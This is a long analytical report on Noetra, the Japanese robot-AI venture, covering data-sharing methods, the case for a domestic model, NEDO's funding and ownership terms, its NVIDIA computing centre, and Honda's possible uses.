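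Each organisation trained a model on its own records, and the software combined the models' parameters into a joint model. It predicted the steels' durability much more accurately than a model trained only on NIMS's data. That is a success, especially as IHI, Kawasaki Heavy and Mitsubishi Heavy compete in power-plant equipment. But the announcement doesn't compare the joint model with one trained on pooled data, so it is unclear how much keeping the records private reduced accuracy. It also doesn't report how much better the joint model was than the companies' own. NIMS and the software company Elix have released the system as open source, and NIMS has offered to coordinate further projects.

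Noetra would find it harder than the NIMS project did, where everyone was predicting the same few quantities for similar materials and could use one format for their records. If one shareholder trains on furnace readings and another on videos of grasping, their models' parameters move in different directions, and the averaged model may work poorly for both.

Model size is another obstacle. A group led by the telecommunications company KDDI used federated learning in a project that ran until fiscal 2025 and produced a multimodal model of about 150 million parameters, according to KDDI's *Research and development of optimized AI technology by secure data coordination*. A trillion-parameter model would be more than 6,000 times as large. Training software commonly keeps about 16 bytes per parameter in memory, for the weight and the numbers that determine its next adjustment. A trillion parameters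 would therefore need 16 terabytes, so every participant would need more than fifty top-end AI chips with 288 gigabytes each before processing any recordings. It takes less memory to keep the large model fixed and train only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. A billion-parameter adapter is about 2 gigabytes, which is easy to send.

Federated learning doesn't guarantee secrecy either, because someone who sees one company's parameter changes can sometimes work out parts of the data behind them. Engineers can hide each company's changes by having company A add a secret random number to its update and company B subtract the same number. If the true updates are 3 and 5 and the secret number is 7, the coordinator receives 10 and −2, which still add up to the correct total of 8. The finished model may still reveal something about its training data, so engineers sometimes add random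 noise as well, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. In Japan, NEDO has chosen an association called ＡＩデータ主権共創機構 for a project on training AI efficiently while keeping data confidential.

With private fine-tuning, a company adapts Noetra's released weights on its own computers and shares nothing. This is the safest method and the easiest to organise, but it does not improve the shared model. If FANUC trains its copy to handle oily castings, Yaskawa's copy does not gain that ability.

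| Method | What leaves the company | Who benefits from its data | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled data | The recordings | Every user of the model | Trust between competitors |
| Federated learning | Parameter changes | Every user of the model | Equipment at each site, unlike data |
| Private fine-tuning | Nothing | Only the company itself | The shared model doesn't improve |

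Private fine-tuning works just as well with a foreign model if the developer has released the weights. The method that best protects factory data therefore gives companies the least reason to choose a Japanese model. Noetra can offer something different only if its shared model was trained on data that foreign developers couldn't get.

### What Noetra has disclosed about its investors' data

Noetra has said little publicly about where its factory data will come from. Tamba told Reuters that companies would be able to manage their own data on its platform, according to IT之家's *日企Noetra CEO直言：公司是日本AI突围最后的机会* (2026). After the launch, 台灣產經新聞網 reported that participating companies could train AI on their production data in a closed environment inside Japan. Both statements are consistent with companies fine-tuning the model privately, and neither commits any shareholder to giving Noetra data.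 Some data will come from outside, since METI's Satoshi Nohara introduced "partner companies for training data" at the launch event, but GENIAC's account doesn't name them.

Noetra has not said publicly whether shareholders must contribute data or whether it will train the general model on what they contribute. It also has not said whether contributors will get anything in return that other users don't, or whether they can withdraw their data later. Withdrawal is difficult once a model has been trained on the data, because the developer can easily delete a company's files but usually has to retrain the model to remove their influence reliably.

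The market-research firm IDC thinks the venture depends on these terms. In IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), Shinya Kato writes that the technical leadership is strong but that the results may be limited if the 44 companies hold back their core data. He also expects trouble if they share it, because each company may then demand a model suited to its own products, and Noetra could end up with one that is "optimal for no one".

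Kato is right about the conflict, but probably asks for more data than Noetra needs. A general model needs data on how parts slip, how doors stick and what a badly stacked pallet looks like, not on a steelmaker's recipe. Hardly anybody treats that kind of information as a trade secret. Shareholders could pool varied recordings of ordinary work and keep their secrets for private fine-tuning. Somebody would still have to pay for the cameras, sensors and labelling.

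### The case for a domestic model

In its summary of the project, NEDO gives three reasons for building a model in Japan. Companies have to protect the data from their sites, foreign developers might not keep supplying their models, and Japan already pays too much abroad for digital services.

Tamba also made the first two arguments in remarks that Asia Times published in early July. He warned that a company that depends on a foreign language model might unintentionally send confidential information abroad. If such a model controlled a production line, he said, a change in foreign law or international affairs could suddenly restrict its use and stop the line.

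Such a cut-off happened in July 2025, when Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara had gone to court. The refinery could make petrol without Microsoft's email, but a factory whose robots were controlled from a foreign data centre would have stopped.

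The danger depends on where the model runs. If a factory sends every camera image to a computer in another country, the operator of that computer can stop the service and may be able to keep the images. A model on the factory's own server poses neither problem, wherever its developer is based. Tamba's example is therefore a good argument against renting a model over the internet, but it doesn't show that the model has to be Japanese.

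The third argument is that a Japanese model could reduce payments to foreign companies. Japan paid about 6.7 trillion yen more for foreign digital services in 2024 than it earned from selling its own abroad. Much of that goes to cloud computing, software and online advertising, which a robot model wouldn't replace. Noetra will also spend heavily on American chips. If every factory came to use foreign robot models whose owners charged by the hour, a domestic alternative could save Japan a lot, but nobody can yet say how much.

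All three reasons reflect a wider unease about depending on others. Reuters' *At risk of becoming an ‘AI colony’* (2026) notes that Japan has courted Microsoft and OpenAI while supporting SoftBank and other domestic companies. Analysts at theCUBE Research argue that dependence becomes a matter of national security once AI runs the machines an economy relies on. Their argument is stronger than the one about fees, because idle factories would harm a country more than expensive chatbots would.

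Some of the people arguing for a Japanese-built model also have a commercial interest in it, though their arguments may still be right. Tamba first promoted sovereign AI, meaning AI under a country's own control, while heading SoftBank's language-model subsidiary, in an interview that SoftBank subtitled "Sovereign AI as a growth driver". Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which is supplying the chips, said at the launch event that Japan should not outsource its "national intellectual capital".

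### The objection from foreign open-weight models

A Japanese company that wants privacy and a secure supply can already download an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) and run it on a server without an internet connection. The company's data then stays in the building, nobody abroad can switch the model off, and there is usually no fee.

It also does not have to accept a much weaker model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December. For each model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index that combines several tests. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

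Companies that don't want a Chinese model can use Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. It was 177 days behind closed models. Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

These indexes test general abilities, not how well a model moves a robot arm. But demand for Noetra's first model, a reasoning model due by March 2027, will depend on those general abilities. If it came out a year behind the best closed models, and free Chinese models stayed three months behind them, a free Chinese model would be about nine months ahead of Noetra's. The experiment with an action head on DeepSeek's model showed that open-weight models are useful for robots too.

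The objection is strong, and it defeats most of the official case as NEDO and Tamba have put it. Three replies remain.

A developer can publish a model's weights and still restrict their use. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a multimodal model from 2025, grants no rights to companies based in the European Union, and a future licence could exclude Japanese companies. But many good models have permissive licences. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable rights to use and change it, so the Japanese version, Qwen3 Swallow, is legally secure.

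Noetra's terms may be stricter than Qwen3's. NEDO requires the company to release the weights within Japan, and 台灣產經新聞網 reports that access will be subject to Japan's revised foreign exchange and trade law. A Japanese manufacturer might then need permission to use the model in its plants in Thailand or Ohio, which it wouldn't need for Qwen3.

Buyers also can't tell how a model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Without it, a factory can't check what the model learned from, and inspecting the weights won't reveal whether a developer trained it to fail in some rare situation. Noetra could show its shareholders the recipe, which would give cautious buyers a reason to choose its model even if it were weaker than its competitors.

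**Future supply.** Chinese and American developers can stop publishing model weights at any time, and their governments can force them to. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Developers could also stop because the models they give away are so expensive to train. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term outlook as mainly an economic question. Its forecast for factory models is fairly optimistic: companies will use open models more for repetitive automation, which would attract investment in efficient, specialised ones.

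If the supply did end, factories would keep the models they already had. A robot that sorts brackets would keep sorting them, and its owner could still train it on new parts. The harm would build up over years as competitors elsewhere got better models. That is a serious risk for an industry that exports robots, but a much slower one than the sudden stop Tamba described.

A country can replace a foreign supplier only if it has people who have trained large models. They have to know how to prepare trillions of words and images, keep thousands of chips working together for months, and notice when a training run is going wrong. Engineers learn most of this by doing it. Adapting Qwen3 teaches them a good deal, but not how to choose the basic design or how to include touch data from the start.

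The best reason for Noetra to exist is the risk that Japan loses access to foreign models. As with insurance, Japan would be paying for something it may never need. The team would have to stay close to the leading developers, because a group that can train only outdated models wouldn't be much help after a cut-off. Japanese factories wouldn't all need to use Noetra's model. A manufacturer could sensibly run Kimi or Qwen3 now, keep its recordings in a format that any model can use, and switch if the supply stopped or Noetra's model became better.

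### Tamba's "last chance"

In the Reuters interview, published on 22 July, Tamba was slightly more cautious than the headlines. According to IT之家, he said this "may" be the last chance, and linked it to Noetra having brought together the people in Japan who had been researching and developing AI. Earlier Japanese efforts had split a small number of experienced engineers between SoftBank, NEC, Preferred Networks and others, each training its own model on a limited budget.

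The Next Web was sceptical, noting that many national AI schemes have raised money but failed before delivering a product. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, supports the project, but said at the launch event that Japan still struggles to compete with the most advanced models.

For language models, "last chance" is probably an exaggeration. Open weights and published methods let a latecomer start close behind the leaders, which is how a public institute in Tokyo could produce Qwen3 Swallow. With robots, a company that has thousands of them at work collects new recordings every day, trains a better model on them and can then sell more robots, but a latecomer can't download those recordings. If Japan does have a deadline, it comes from this cycle. Noetra could start this cycle before its big computing centre opens in 2028,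 but its shareholders would first have to put cameras and force sensors on their production lines and agree on who may use the recordings.

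## Public money, computing power and who owns the results

The computing centre planned for 2028 will probably take most of FRONTia's public money. A hundred Noetra engineers at 20 million yen a year each would use only 2 billion of the 387.3 billion yen that METI announced for fiscal 2026. The state will own the models because it pays the costs, so the 44 shareholders get fewer rights than investors in a technology company normally would.

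### A ceiling of one trillion yen

NEDO set a normal limit of 383.4 billion yen for fiscal 2026 in its call for proposals. The amount METI announced in June was 3.9 billion yen higher. The difference may cover the surveys and review committees that NEDO runs alongside the project.

The five-year total of about 1 trillion yen is less certain. NEDO's call contained no such figure and asked applicants to propose a provisional total. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, describes it as an upper limit and says the later money depends on progress in development. IDC's statement that FRONTia "commits" the trillion yen is therefore too strong.

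If the full trillion yen is paid, about 613 billion yen remains for the last four years, or 153 billion a year, which is 40% of the first year's amount. The first payment is probably so large because of the hardware. IDC also assumes that most of it will go on infrastructure, and calculates that it equals more than half of Japan's AI infrastructure market in 2025.

The money is for the year ending in March 2027, but construction of the centre doesn't start until April 2027. Until then Noetra has to rent computers, and renting 10,000 chips for seven months at 500 yen an hour each would cost only about 25 billion yen. So either Noetra pays for much of the hardware in advance, or NEDO carries a large part of the money into later years. Neither organisation has disclosed which.

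The fiscal 2027 budget has not decided this yet. Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* reported in August that METI would request 7,726.8 billion yen. Of this, 4,525 billion yen falls under a new quota, with no preset ceiling, for investments that include AI and semiconductors. The report gives no separate figure for FRONTia. The project's average annual share, 153 billion yen, would be about 3% of the quota, so it could easily fit. The government usually approves its draft budget in late December.

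Noetra and its four lead companies have not published how much the investors paid. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* reports that the four hold a majority of the shares, and IDC calls the 44 companies' stakes "modest". Their capital can pay for things the contract excludes, but it could not have bought the computers.

### A contract instead of a subsidy

NEDO is commissioning the work, although press reports call the money aid. It pays for the work and takes ownership of most of the results, whereas a company with an ordinary subsidy pays part of the cost of its own project and keeps the results. NEDO's contract terms for the development track, dated 15 May 2026, list the costs it will cover, including buildings, machines, wages, rented computers and electricity, but have no item for profit. Noetra can normally add 10% for overheads.

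NEDO writes in its basic plan for the project that it chose this arrangement partly because a competitive model needs so many GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculations in AI training, that no Japanese company could easily pay for them alone. NEDO also thinks demand for a Japanese general model could depend heavily on whether foreign governments apply their trade controls outside their own borders. A company can't plan a business around another country's export policy, so the state is taking that risk.

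According to The Next Web, the first payment comes from Japan's GX Economy Transition Bonds, which the government issues to finance the move away from fossil fuels and plans to repay from charges on carbon emissions. NEDO therefore required applicants to help lower carbon dioxide emissions in Japan and to measure the effect. Officials argue that Japan has little energy of its own and that foreign developers may not care how much electricity their models use.

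A centre drawing 140 megawatts all year would use 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity. At about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly Japan's current average, that would emit about half a million tonnes a year. Japan's steelmakers emit well over 100 million tonnes a year, so a model that helped them cut emissions by half a percent would offset the centre's. A cut of that size is possible, but nothing Noetra has planned for its first two models would directly achieve it.

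### What the yearly review can stop

The first contract runs until the end of March 2028. NEDO can change, cut or end the work sooner, although The Next Web writes that the contract locks in the first two years. From fiscal 2026, a committee of outside experts will hold a stage-gate review every year. It will test the models whose weights Noetra provides to Japanese developers, compare them with progress elsewhere, and decide whether the project should continue. NEDO can also reduce the budget if government policy changes.

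The first stage gate, due by March 2027, comes just before construction begins. Stopping would cost least then, but the committee will have at most an early language model to judge. Construction should be well under way by the second gate, in fiscal 2027. The contract expires about three months before the centre opens. NEDO normally covers only costs that arise and fall due for payment during the contract period, so Noetra needs a renewal to finish the centre with public money.

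Ending the project at that point would leave thousands of expensive chips without a user, so a committee unhappy with the models would more likely change the targets or the management. NEDO still has some leverage because it owns any equipment costing 500,000 yen or more that Noetra buys with contract money and that lasts at least a year. It could give the machines to another developer, but it would struggle to find one, since SoftBank, NEC, Preferred Networks, Fujitsu and Sakana AI are all shareholders in Noetra.

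This rule also helps determine who carries the financial risk of the chips. The government will own any chips Noetra buys with contract money, while a leasing company will own any that Noetra leases. The Next Web, however, stresses that Noetra is establishing the centre and that this differs from a government buying hardware. NEDO and Noetra have to agree during the project on what happens to NEDO's equipment afterwards. The chips will be almost three years old by March 2031 but still useful for running models, so they will be worth a lot to whoever gets them.

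### NEDO as the owner of the model

Japan normally lets companies keep the inventions they make with public research money, a right the American Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gave to universities and small firms. NEDO has suspended the Japanese rule for FRONTia's development track. In its call, NEDO explains that the model will be most useful as infrastructure for many Japanese companies, and that no single company should have a monopoly on it.

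If a Noetra engineer invents a faster way to train a model on video, for example, Noetra applies for the patent in its own name and transfers it to NEDO free of charge once the patent office has registered it. NEDO covers the application costs. To use the patent after that, Noetra has to apply to NEDO for a licence, and it can ask for a lower fee. NEDO grants the licence if the planned use benefits the economy and the applicant has the skills and money to carry it out.

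NEDO also receives the copyright in programs and databases, along with manuals, know-how it designates, and other works meant for licensing to third parties. The terms do not mention model weights by name. NEDO presumably counts them under one of these categories, since it could hardly treat the model as shared infrastructure without controlling the weights.

The same terms allow an exception that could matter to investors, an exclusive "priority" licence. The inventor or the inventor's company can apply for it or name another company to receive it. It normally lasts up to five years, but NEDO can extend it if the holder needs longer to recover an investment. While it runs, NEDO can't license the invention to anyone else, although existing licensees keep their rights. The holder has to pay the registration and maintenance costs, deal with infringements and try to bring the invention into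 use quickly.

So a shareholder could get exclusive use of part of the results. For work by an engineer on loan from Preferred Networks, Noetra and Preferred Networks would need to agree on which of them can apply. NEDO can refuse an application if it gives reasons, and it would have a very good reason to refuse one for the main weights, since exclusive use of them would defeat the project's purpose. An exclusive licence for a training method or factory software seems more likely.

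On AIST's exploratory track, however, the universities and institutes keep their inventions, because NEDO's special terms for it contain no transfer of rights and the ordinary rule applies. NEDO wants researchers there to put their results to use quickly. Okanohara and Ijiri work on both tracks. If one of them has an idea that improves both a research prototype and Noetra's model, who owns it will depend on which track they were working on at the time, so the two organisations will need careful records. Noetra may also need a licence from a university to use the research that FRONTia paid for.

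### What remains for an investor

NEDO requires Noetra to release the weights in Japan during the project, and Jiji Press reports that an improved version should follow every fiscal year. According to NVIDIA (2026), the weights will be "broadly available" to Japanese developers and companies. A robot maker with shares in Noetra will therefore have no exclusive right to the model, and a competitor that paid nothing should be able to download the same files. NEDO's summary of the project doesn't specify whether the Japanese subsidiary of a foreign company would count as domestic.

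Dividends also look unlikely for some years. The contract covers costs without a profit, and Noetra can't charge a monopoly price for a model that NEDO wants everyone to use. It could earn money by running the model for customers or adapting it to their work. Without such income by April 2031, when the public contract is over, its shareholders may have to pay for model updates and the computers' electricity.

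Shareholders' remaining advantage is mostly knowledge. A company that lends Noetra an engineer gets back somebody who knows how the model was trained and where it fails. The company can also start preparing its own recordings before Noetra releases the weights, and press for training data that suits its machines. This could put a shareholder perhaps a year ahead of a company that waits for the release.

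That is a reasonable return on the tens of millions of yen that Jiji's sources mentioned for some of the later investors. But it is a poor return for a company that contributes valuable factory data, because everyone who uses the weights gets the improvement. The ownership terms therefore make it harder for Noetra to get the data it needs. NEDO could help by giving contributors access a few months early, with little harm to other users.

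### Borrowed computers, then 27,500 of its own

Noetra is starting on computers run by Japan-based providers, but the joint release published by Honda does not name them. SoftBank is an obvious candidate because it promised to contribute AI infrastructure. In July 2025, SoftBank (2025) reported that its platform had more than 10,000 GPUs with a combined speed of 13.7 exaflops, or 13.7 billion billion calculations a second. Over 4,000 of the GPUs were from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. If Noetra rents these machines, SoftBank will be both a shareholder in Noetra and a paid supplier to it.

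The new centre will have about 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs and 13,750 of its Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that feed data to the GPUs. NVIDIA sells the chips in racks of 72 GPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* reports 382 racks, which gives 27,504 GPUs. The planned capacity of 140 megawatts is about 5 kilowatts per GPU, including power for the CPUs, network and cooling.

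Nobody has published a price for the racks. If Noetra spent its entire 387.3 billion yen on them, it could pay about 1 billion yen for each, but the budget also has to cover staff, rented computers and construction. The order is modest by international standards. ChinaTechNews' *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg story, contrasts it with Microsoft's plans for data centres containing hundreds of thousands of Vera Rubin systems.

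The centre's site is still unconfirmed. *What Is "Noetra," the 44-Company Alliance Led by SoftBank?* (Hamamoto, 2026) places it in SoftBank's former Sharp factory in Sakai and attributes this to the official announcement, but neither the joint release nor NVIDIA's names a site. The April press reports mentioned Sakai only as one of the places where Noetra would process data.

Sakai would be a sensible site because it has a very large building and a strong power supply. According to Mingtiandi, SoftBank plans a 150-megawatt data centre there that could later grow beyond 250 megawatts. Noetra's machines would use almost all of the first 150 megawatts, leaving little for SoftBank's other customers, so SoftBank would probably need the expansion. That need would also explain why construction starts only in April 2027, even though the factory building already exists.

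### How much a 90-day run could do

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of calculations. If a centre has $n$ chips with a top speed of $s$ calculations a second, and keeps them usefully busy for a fraction $u$ of a run lasting $t$ seconds, the total is

$$C = n \times s \times u \times t$$

The fraction $u$ is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. A value of 0.35 is realistic for a large run. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds.

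A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. NVIDIA lists a Rubin GPU at about 4 petaflops (4 million billion calculations a second) with 16-bit numbers and 17.5 petaflops with 8-bit numbers. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers where this doesn't harm the model.

| Computers | Top speed | Calculations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank's platform of July 2025 | 13.7 exaflops | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 8 months |
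| Noetra's centre, 16-bit | 110 exaflops | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 30 days |
| Noetra's centre, 8-bit | 480 exaflops | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 7 days |

IDC reports that the centre's theoretical 8-bit speed will be at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, AIST's AI supercomputer. ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 of NVIDIA's older H200 chips, which together reach about 12 exaflops at that precision. Thirty times that is about 360 exaflops, enough for nearly 10²⁷ calculations in 90 days.

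The last column uses 10²⁶ operations because American rules have used that number as a threshold for the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same number in its definition of a frontier model. Noetra's centre could perform 10²⁶ operations in one to four weeks.

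The trillion-parameter model in the press reports is within reach too. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens need

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

That is eight or nine days at 8-bit precision. A mixture-of-experts model would need much less computing, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Video would add many tokens, but Noetra would have enough computing power to train on several times as many.

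The centre is large enough to train a very large model, so a weak result would more likely come from the data or the methods. But the main training run will have to share the machines with other work. Noetra's departments will need much of the centre for experiments, and NVIDIA expects organisations across Japan to have access too. Nobody has announced how they will share it.

### Ten months to the fiscal 2028 deadline

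If the centre opens on 1 June 2028, Noetra will have ten months before the omni-modal model is due at the end of March 2029. Suppose the engineers need six weeks to test the racks and replace faulty parts, three months for the main training run, two months to teach the model to follow instructions, and six weeks for evaluation and release. That makes eight months, which leaves two in reserve. If they had to restart the main run halfway through, they would lose six weeks of that reserve.

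Noetra can save time by preparing the data and testing smaller versions of the model on rented machines, and it could train the whole model on them too. If it had all of SoftBank's 2025 platform for 90 days, it could train a 300-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. A delay in construction therefore need not ruin the omni-modal model. It would do more harm in the following two years, when Noetra plans to train its world model on large amounts of video.

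Noetra's machines will also be behind the best available almost from the day they start, because NVIDIA began supplying Rubin chips in 2026 and plans newer generations for 2027 and 2028. Waiting for newer chips would lose more time than it saved.

### A Japanese model on American chips

NVIDIA supplies the GPUs, the CPUs, the network and the design of the centre. The Next Web objects that Japan has handed everything to one American company and will own its models while "renting the silicon". This reliance is awkward because the project's backers warn about foreign suppliers. NEDO's plan cites foreign trade controls as a reason for public funding, and advanced AI chips are among the exports the United States already controls most tightly.

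Noetra is most vulnerable before the chips arrive. The American government could require an export licence, or NVIDIA could serve bigger customers first if supplies ran short. The chips also depend on factories in Taiwan. A long delay for any of these reasons would leave Noetra with a building but only rented computers to work with.

The danger is smaller once the chips are installed. They keep working without NVIDIA's permission, though Noetra would still want spare parts and software updates. If 5% of the chips failed every year and nobody could replace them, 86% would still be running after three years. The finished models are safer still, because their weights are numbers and engineers can adapt them to run on another maker's chips. If NVIDIA cut Japan off, a factory that used Noetra's model could keep running, but Noetra's work on the next model would slow down.

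That is the best reply to the objection, but it also applies to foreign open-weight models. Anyone who accepts the slow risk with chips can't treat the same risk with models as an emergency. But Japan can more realistically replace foreign models than foreign chips. It has people who can train a large model and could have more within a few years. Preferred Networks designs AI chips and the government is backing a new chipmaker, Rapidus, but neither is likely to equip a centre of this size by 2028. It is therefore sensible for Japan to start by buying the chips and learning to build the models.

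Shinya Kato of IDC similarly writes that Japan has secured a position between independence and subordination by keeping its field data and the models built from it. He also warns that using NVIDIA's technology could deepen Japan's dependence. This would most likely happen through software. NVIDIA plans to offer Noetra's weights alongside its own Cosmos and GR00T models, and IDC reports that FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed to building on NVIDIA's models in the same week that Noetra launched. If their robots come to depend on those models, owning Noetra's will protect Japan much less.

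Noetra could limit the risk at modest cost by storing spare parts and regularly testing its training software on another maker's chips. It will have to buy new hardware around 2031 if it wants to stay close to the leading developers. Without these preparations, it would have little choice but to order from NVIDIA again, at whatever price and on whatever terms Washington then allowed.

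## Why Honda and the electronics makers joined

Honda, Sony, NEC and Mitsubishi Electric all want to use Noetra's work in their own businesses. But in their statements at the July launch, none named a machine that would run on a Noetra model or gave a date. Press reports in April had been more definite, especially about Honda's cars. The companies' other projects often show why they joined more clearly than the statements or the press reports do.

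### Honda's cars

Nikkei Asia reported that Honda would use the model in self-driving cars. SiliconANGLE took this to mean that Honda would be the first user, while DIGITIMES Asia wrote "among the first". Jiji Press's report the same day as Nikkei's did not mention any use in cars. In July, Honda's president, Toshihiro Mibe, promised to use the company's manufacturing experience to bring the venture's technology into practical use sooner, in fields including mobility and robotics.

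Honda is already developing a new driving system with Helm.ai, an American driving-software company, and Noetra has no known part in it. Honda has worked with Helm.ai since 2019, invested in it in 2022 and signed a joint development agreement with it in July 2025. That October, Honda announced that it would invest more. The system is end-to-end, meaning AI handles everything from interpreting the camera images to operating the car. According to the July 2025 announcement, *Helm.ai and Honda Motor Co. Agree to Multi-Year ADAS Joint Development*, it will help with steering and acceleration along the whole route, on motorways and in cities, but the driver has to pay attention all the time. This makes it driver assistance rather than the self-driving described in the April reports.

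In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported that Honda aimed to put the technology in important electric and hybrid models by 2027. At a briefing in May 2026, Honda (2026) gave the launch year as 2028 but said the work was going to plan. Honda plans to put the system in more than 15 models over five years. The first in Japan will be the new Vezel, a small SUV.

| Date | Honda's plans | Noetra's plans |
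| --- | --- | --- |
| By March 2027 | | First reasoning model |
| 2028 | Next driver-assistance system goes on sale | Computing centre opens in June |
| By March 2029 | | Omni-modal model |
| From fiscal 2029 | Control units and operating system shared with Nissan | |
| Fiscal 2030 | | Real-world native AI |
| 2030s | Remotely controlled robot | |

The omni-modal model will come too late for the first of these cars, because carmakers must settle and test a design long before launch. It could help with later versions, since the rollout lasts five years.

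Honda plans to invest 1 trillion yen in software in the three years to March 2029, which equals the maximum the state expects to spend on FRONTia over five years. Noetra is probably a small side investment for Honda, even if its stake cost many times what the later investors paid.

Honda has a recent reason to want a supplier it partly owns. It had planned a driverless taxi service in Tokyo with General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, but GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. Honda is still relying on an American partner for its next system, and in China it will use local driver-assistance technology. The day after Noetra's launch, *Honda, Acura add Google Gemini AI assistant in US models* (Youd, 2026) reported that Honda plans to offer Google's Gemini assistant in all its US models.

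Japan is therefore the most likely place for a Noetra model to appear in a Honda car. The easiest use would be a voice assistant based on the first reasoning model, because it would not need a camera or control the brakes. This is a guess, but it could be ready years before a driving model.

### From a camera image to the brakes

An unfamiliar obstacle is the best case for using a general model in a car. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, or 16.7 metres a second, and a crumpled blue tarpaulin is lying across its lane 50 metres ahead. If $t$ is the time before the brakes act and $a$ is the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

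$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the second term is 23 metres. The remaining 27 metres give the car about 1.6 seconds to recognise the problem, choose a response and apply the brakes.

The software uses overlapping camera images to estimate how far away everything in them is. A conventional detector recognizes categories it has learned, such as cars and pedestrians, which may not include tarpaulins. Engineers therefore also use occupancy, in which the software divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates which ones contain something solid. It can then mark a tarpaulin as an obstacle without identifying it.

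*Foundation4D* (Zhou, 2026) describes a single network that estimates distance, detects objects and maps occupied space from several cameras. Training it on all three tasks raised its detection score by 1.2 points compared with training on detection alone. Learning to detect objects also reduced its error in estimating the cameras' positions on the car by 13.4%. These results modestly support the idea behind Noetra, that broad training also makes a model better at particular tasks.

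The car now has to decide what to do about the tarpaulin. An occupancy map shows its shape but not that the wind might lift it or that something hard might be underneath. A model trained on a wide range of text and video is more likely to account for these risks. It might propose slowing down and moving to the right, while simpler software proposes braking in the lane.

NVIDIA's design for its Alpamayo 2 Super driving model uses both kinds of software. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a report on a September self-driving conference, explains that a conventional system and a reasoning model each produce a path, and a separate layer then compares the paths and picks one. If a cyclist were in the space to the right, this layer should pick the path that brakes in the lane. The car's controllers would then turn that path into brake pressure and steering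 angles.

Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters. To meet the time limit in a car, NVIDIA distills it into a model of about 2 billion parameters and stores each weight with fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight, a computer that reads 273 gigabytes a second, like the Jetson robot computer, needs at least 125 milliseconds to read the large model once and 7 milliseconds to read the small one. If the model generates 20 tokens of reasoning before the car acts, and the computer has to read the model again for each token, the reading takes about 2.5 seconds for the large model and 0.15 seconds for the small one. With the large model, the reasoning would finish too late for the car to stop before the tarpaulin.

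Honda would therefore use a Noetra model mostly outside the car. The model could act as the teacher for a small driving model, search years of recordings for strange obstacles, or generate new scenes for testing. Zhou also used Foundation4D's output to help reconstruct recorded streets for simulation from camera video, without laser measurements. An engineer could then add a tarpaulin to the simulation of a street where the test car had never encountered one.

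Even the teacher arguably doesn't have to be large. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only driving model with 68 million parameters. It did better than two of NVIDIA's earlier models, Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, in NVIDIA's own simulator, AlpaSim. KE:SAI trained it in less than a day on eight chips. NVIDIA, by contrast, had used 80,000 hours of selected driving data for Alpamayo 1.

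KE:SAI's training method addresses two known faults in models that imitate human drivers. One is the copycat problem, in which a model learns to repeat what the car was just doing. A car waiting at a red light may stay there after the light turns green, because stationary cars in the recordings usually remain stationary a moment later. The other is a tendency to steer straight for the next point on the navigation route, even if the road bends.

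This result seriously weakens the case for a trillion-parameter driving model. But it came from simulation, where a good overall score depends mostly on handling ordinary traffic. A large model might still be worth its cost in rare cases like the tarpaulin, which cause many of the hardest safety problems. Honda could test this fairly cheaply by training two small models, one with a large teacher and one without, and comparing them on the same set of strange obstacles.

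### Honda's robots and design offices

Robotics fits Noetra's schedule better than cars do. Honda retired ASIMO, its walking humanoid, in 2022 and now uses the name for its in-car operating system. In 2021 Honda presented plans for a remote-controlled robot with many-jointed fingers, which it hopes to put to practical use in the 2030s. Noetra's model is due in fiscal 2030, so it should be ready by then if the project succeeds.

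Controlling a robot hand remotely is difficult because the operator can't feel the object properly and the video is delayed. A general model could take over part of the job. If the operator reached towards a jar, it could infer that they wanted to open it, and a smaller model could position the fingers. Each session would also record images together with a skilled person's movements, the kind of data Noetra's shareholders lack.

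At the September conference, the automotive consultant Jaechol Park argued that self-driving cars and humanoid robots share much of their technology and supply chain, which is why Tesla and Hyundai work on both. The same reasoning applies to Honda and may explain why Mibe mentioned mobility and robotics together.

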